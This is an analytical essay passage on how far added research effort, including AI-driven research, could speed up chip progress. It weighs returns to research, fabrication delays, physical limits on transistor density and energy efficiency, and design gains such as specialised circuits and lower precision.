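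| λ | β | Tenfold density, effort constant | Tenfold density, ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 7.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.0 years | 3.9 years |

Even a λ of zero would fit the smooth growth in the record. In that case, progress would depend only on time, extra research effort would achieve nothing, and companies would spend more on research only because they earn more. That is hard to believe of an industry that watches its budgets, but smooth growth alone can't rule it out. Bloom and colleagues mention that chipmakers often treat a doubling of density as a target. If chipmakers hired whoever they needed to stay on schedule, they planned the steady growth, so it is poor evidence of how fast they could have gone.

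To estimate λ, economists would need cases in which effort changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work. The closest case is the late 1990s, when the industry began introducing a new process every two years instead of every three. Effort was already rising, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from extra research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two relevant tasks as future work: measuring the return to research when growth is not steady, and adding a separate hardware sector to its model.

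### Delays and equipment

A tenfold rise in density is 3.3 doublings. Achieving this in ten months would require a doubling every three months, but building a plant alone takes two to three years, and the equation has no term for such delays.

Suppose that at the old pace of two years per doubling, one year was spent thinking and the other waiting for wafers, machines and buildings. Ten times the thinking would cut the first year to about five weeks and leave the second unchanged. A doubling would then take 1.1 years, and a tenfold rise about 3.7 years instead of 6.6. Even with unlimited thinking, a tenfold rise would take 3.3 years. The even split is a guess, but any fixed wait sets a similar limit.

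Engineers could try to get around the limit by making each generation a bigger step. Yudkowsky argues more generally in the MIRI reply that smart agents deliberately bypass bottlenecks and often succeed. Chipmakers have done so several times, for example by stacking flash memory cells when they could not shrink them. But bigger steps are riskier. At 10 nm, Intel aimed for 2.7 times the density of its previous process and finished years late.

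Waits matter even more if AI running on the chips does the research. Forethought describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI does all the work of sustaining Moore's law. When computers double in speed, the AI researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

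Diminishing returns hardly change this result. With a β of 0.2, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before, and the series adds up to 4.7 years. But if a fixed delay keeps every doubling from taking less than a year, the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1.15, and growth then settles at one doubling a year. Forethought proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one trip around the loop falls rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each trip brings a larger improvement than the last.

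Engineers have long designed chips on computers, but nothing like this has happened so far. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites chip-design tools as an earlier feedback loop and argues that AI could differ by taking over a growing share of the research. In chipmaking, that share includes design and simulation but not wafer processing.

Equipment limits the return to thinking in another way. The effort in the 18-fold study includes spending on equipment and materials, as the OECD points out. Ten times the effort therefore means ten times as many test wafers, machines and engineers, which is a bigger change than more thinking alone.

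How much smaller depends on how well thinking can substitute for equipment. Economists often assume that output is proportional to the product of the inputs, each raised to its share of the budget. If half the budget pays for people, ten times as many people with the same equipment would multiply effective effort by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Starting from the old growth rate, a tenfold rise in density would then take 2.6 years, compared with 0.8 if effective effort rose tenfold. If engineers can learn nothing more without more wafers, the extra people add almost nothing.

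Yudkowsky's own guess about AI research gives a similar result. In the MIRI reply, he imagines researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. That corresponds to a λ of 0.57, so ten times the thinking would bring 3.7 times the progress. The example supports his point that thinking speed matters. But developing a chip process consists largely of physical experiments, which the example excludes, so the speedup should be lower for chips.

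### More researchers and better ones

The 18-fold estimate is based entirely on adding more human researchers, weighted by their pay. An engineer paid twice the average counts as two average engineers, even if two average engineers could never have had that engineer's ideas.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a 1999 chess game, Kasparov versus the World. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with help from four chess masters. On this evidence, one slightly better mind can outperform many others working in parallel, perhaps because people share their thoughts slowly. But this was a single game, and chess suits the argument unusually well because a player can work out a move without experiments.

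Alexander considers a related explanation for slow progress, that only a few geniuses in a field matter and most later recruits add nothing, but rejects it as insufficient because today's population is far larger than ancient Greece's and should produce more geniuses. This is a fair objection to the idea that talent has run out, but it provides little evidence about minds better than any human's, because no field has ever employed them.

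Lam Research's etching contest is closer to chipmaking. In it, senior engineers needed about half as much money as junior ones to make the same progress. Hiring more junior engineers would have let the team run more experiments at once, but each experiment would have cost the same. Better judgement reduces the number of experiments needed, which is especially useful in a plant where experiments are slow and expensive.

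A better engineer may be worth more to a chipmaker than the equation suggests, and an additional average engineer may be worth less. The factor of two from seven or more years of experience is a modest gain, and nobody knows how far that gain would continue. Even the best possible engineer would need some wafers to find rare failures.

### How much room is left

The equation also assumes that progress can continue forever. With a β of 0.2, each factor of ten takes 1.6 times as much work as the one before, but real transistors have a minimum size. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that miniaturisation will probably stop by the time key dimensions reach 0.7 nm, slightly more than one lattice constant of silicon.

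The improvements now in laboratories fall well short of a tenfold gain in density. Stacking the two transistor types in a CFET would at most double density. Shortening the gate to 5 nm with a two-dimensional material would multiply it by about another 1.26, for a total gain of at most about 2.5. The remaining factor of four would have to come from shorter cells, tighter wiring or more layers of transistors, though extra layers would be hard to cool.

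Energy efficiency has more room to improve. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that CMOS processors could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023 at simple arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. Their estimate starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT × ln(2) of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

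A transistor that switched with so little energy would make constant errors, and avoiding them takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy. Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and assume 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. That gives between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ operations per joule, with a geometric midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶. After adding the energy lost in wires and through leakage, their limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about a quarter of that midpoint.

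Wires are a problem because their capacitance per millimetre hardly changes as they get thinner. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the materials needed tend to be too brittle for chip manufacturing. According to Ho and colleagues, sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, while a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 150. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip therefore takes about 64 times as much energy as doing one arithmetic operation on it.

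The factor of 200 is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, since the range for transistor switching alone spans more than three orders of magnitude. Taken at face value, it equals 7.6 doublings. GPU efficiency at a fixed precision had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would reach the limit in 21 years. If that pace has continued since 2023, about a 90-fold improvement remains. Progress ten times faster would reach the limit in less than two years, so high returns to research would end this kind of progress sooner. Ho and colleagues add on Epoch AI's website that returns to hardware research may fall rapidly if chips are close to the limit.

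Other kinds of chip could go further. Forethought estimates that today's best chips do about 10¹³ operations per joule. It assumes ten bit erasures per operation, so chips at Landauer's limit could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 3 million times as many. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle be even more efficient.

No one has built a competitive processor of that kind. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that alternatives are unlikely to take over, because many people have tried and none has overtaken present chips despite the enormous reward. This record is a reasonable guide to what human engineers will achieve in the next decade or two. It is weaker evidence about what a much larger research effort could achieve, because the industry has spent most of its money improving the technology it already had.

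### Gains that don't need smaller transistors

Chip buyers want computing, and density is only one way to provide it. TSMC's figures imply that new processes made transistors about 2.2 times as energy-efficient between N5 in 2020 and N2 in late 2025, a doubling every five years. GPU efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests almost half of the GPU doublings came from better designs.

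Specialised circuits have been the largest source of gains from better design, with a roughly thousandfold advantage in efficiency over general-purpose processors. A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy fetching and scheduling instructions. A GPU shares the circuitry for this work among many arithmetic units, and a chip built only for neural networks shares it among even more, but each step reduces the range of tasks the chip can do.

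Considerable overhead remains even in AI processors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, but Ho and colleagues calculate that it completes only about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. They guess that at least a third of the chip serves such arithmetic, which works out to about 49,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Designers cannot remove all of this tenfold overhead, because the arithmetic units need memory, control and wiring, but they could reduce it without a new manufacturing process.

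Lower precision saves transistors. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, a sixteenth as many as a 16-bit one. Fitting sixteen times as many multipliers in the same area is equivalent to four doublings of density, or eight years of Moore's law at its old pace. Actual gains are smaller, because memory and wiring shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. Nvidia's B200 does about four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

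Neural networks can use such coarse numbers because small errors in individual operations tend to have little effect on the result. Researchers learned this through mathematics and computer experiments, without building a new plant. A new design for an existing process still needs masks and several months of manufacturing, but it avoids years of process development. Extra thinking should therefore produce results sooner in design than in shrinking transistors.

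Koomey likewise sees room for improvement in software, algorithms and the organisation of hardware (the top of the computing stack), as well as in smaller switches. Koomey argues that these improvements will require changes in organisations and business models as well as in technology. A chip built around one algorithm loses much of its value when programmers switch to another, so chipmakers and programmers have to plan together.

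Many design gains are also available only once. A task that has moved from a general-purpose processor to a specialised circuit cannot gain from that move again, and designers who already use 4-bit numbers can halve the precision only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.
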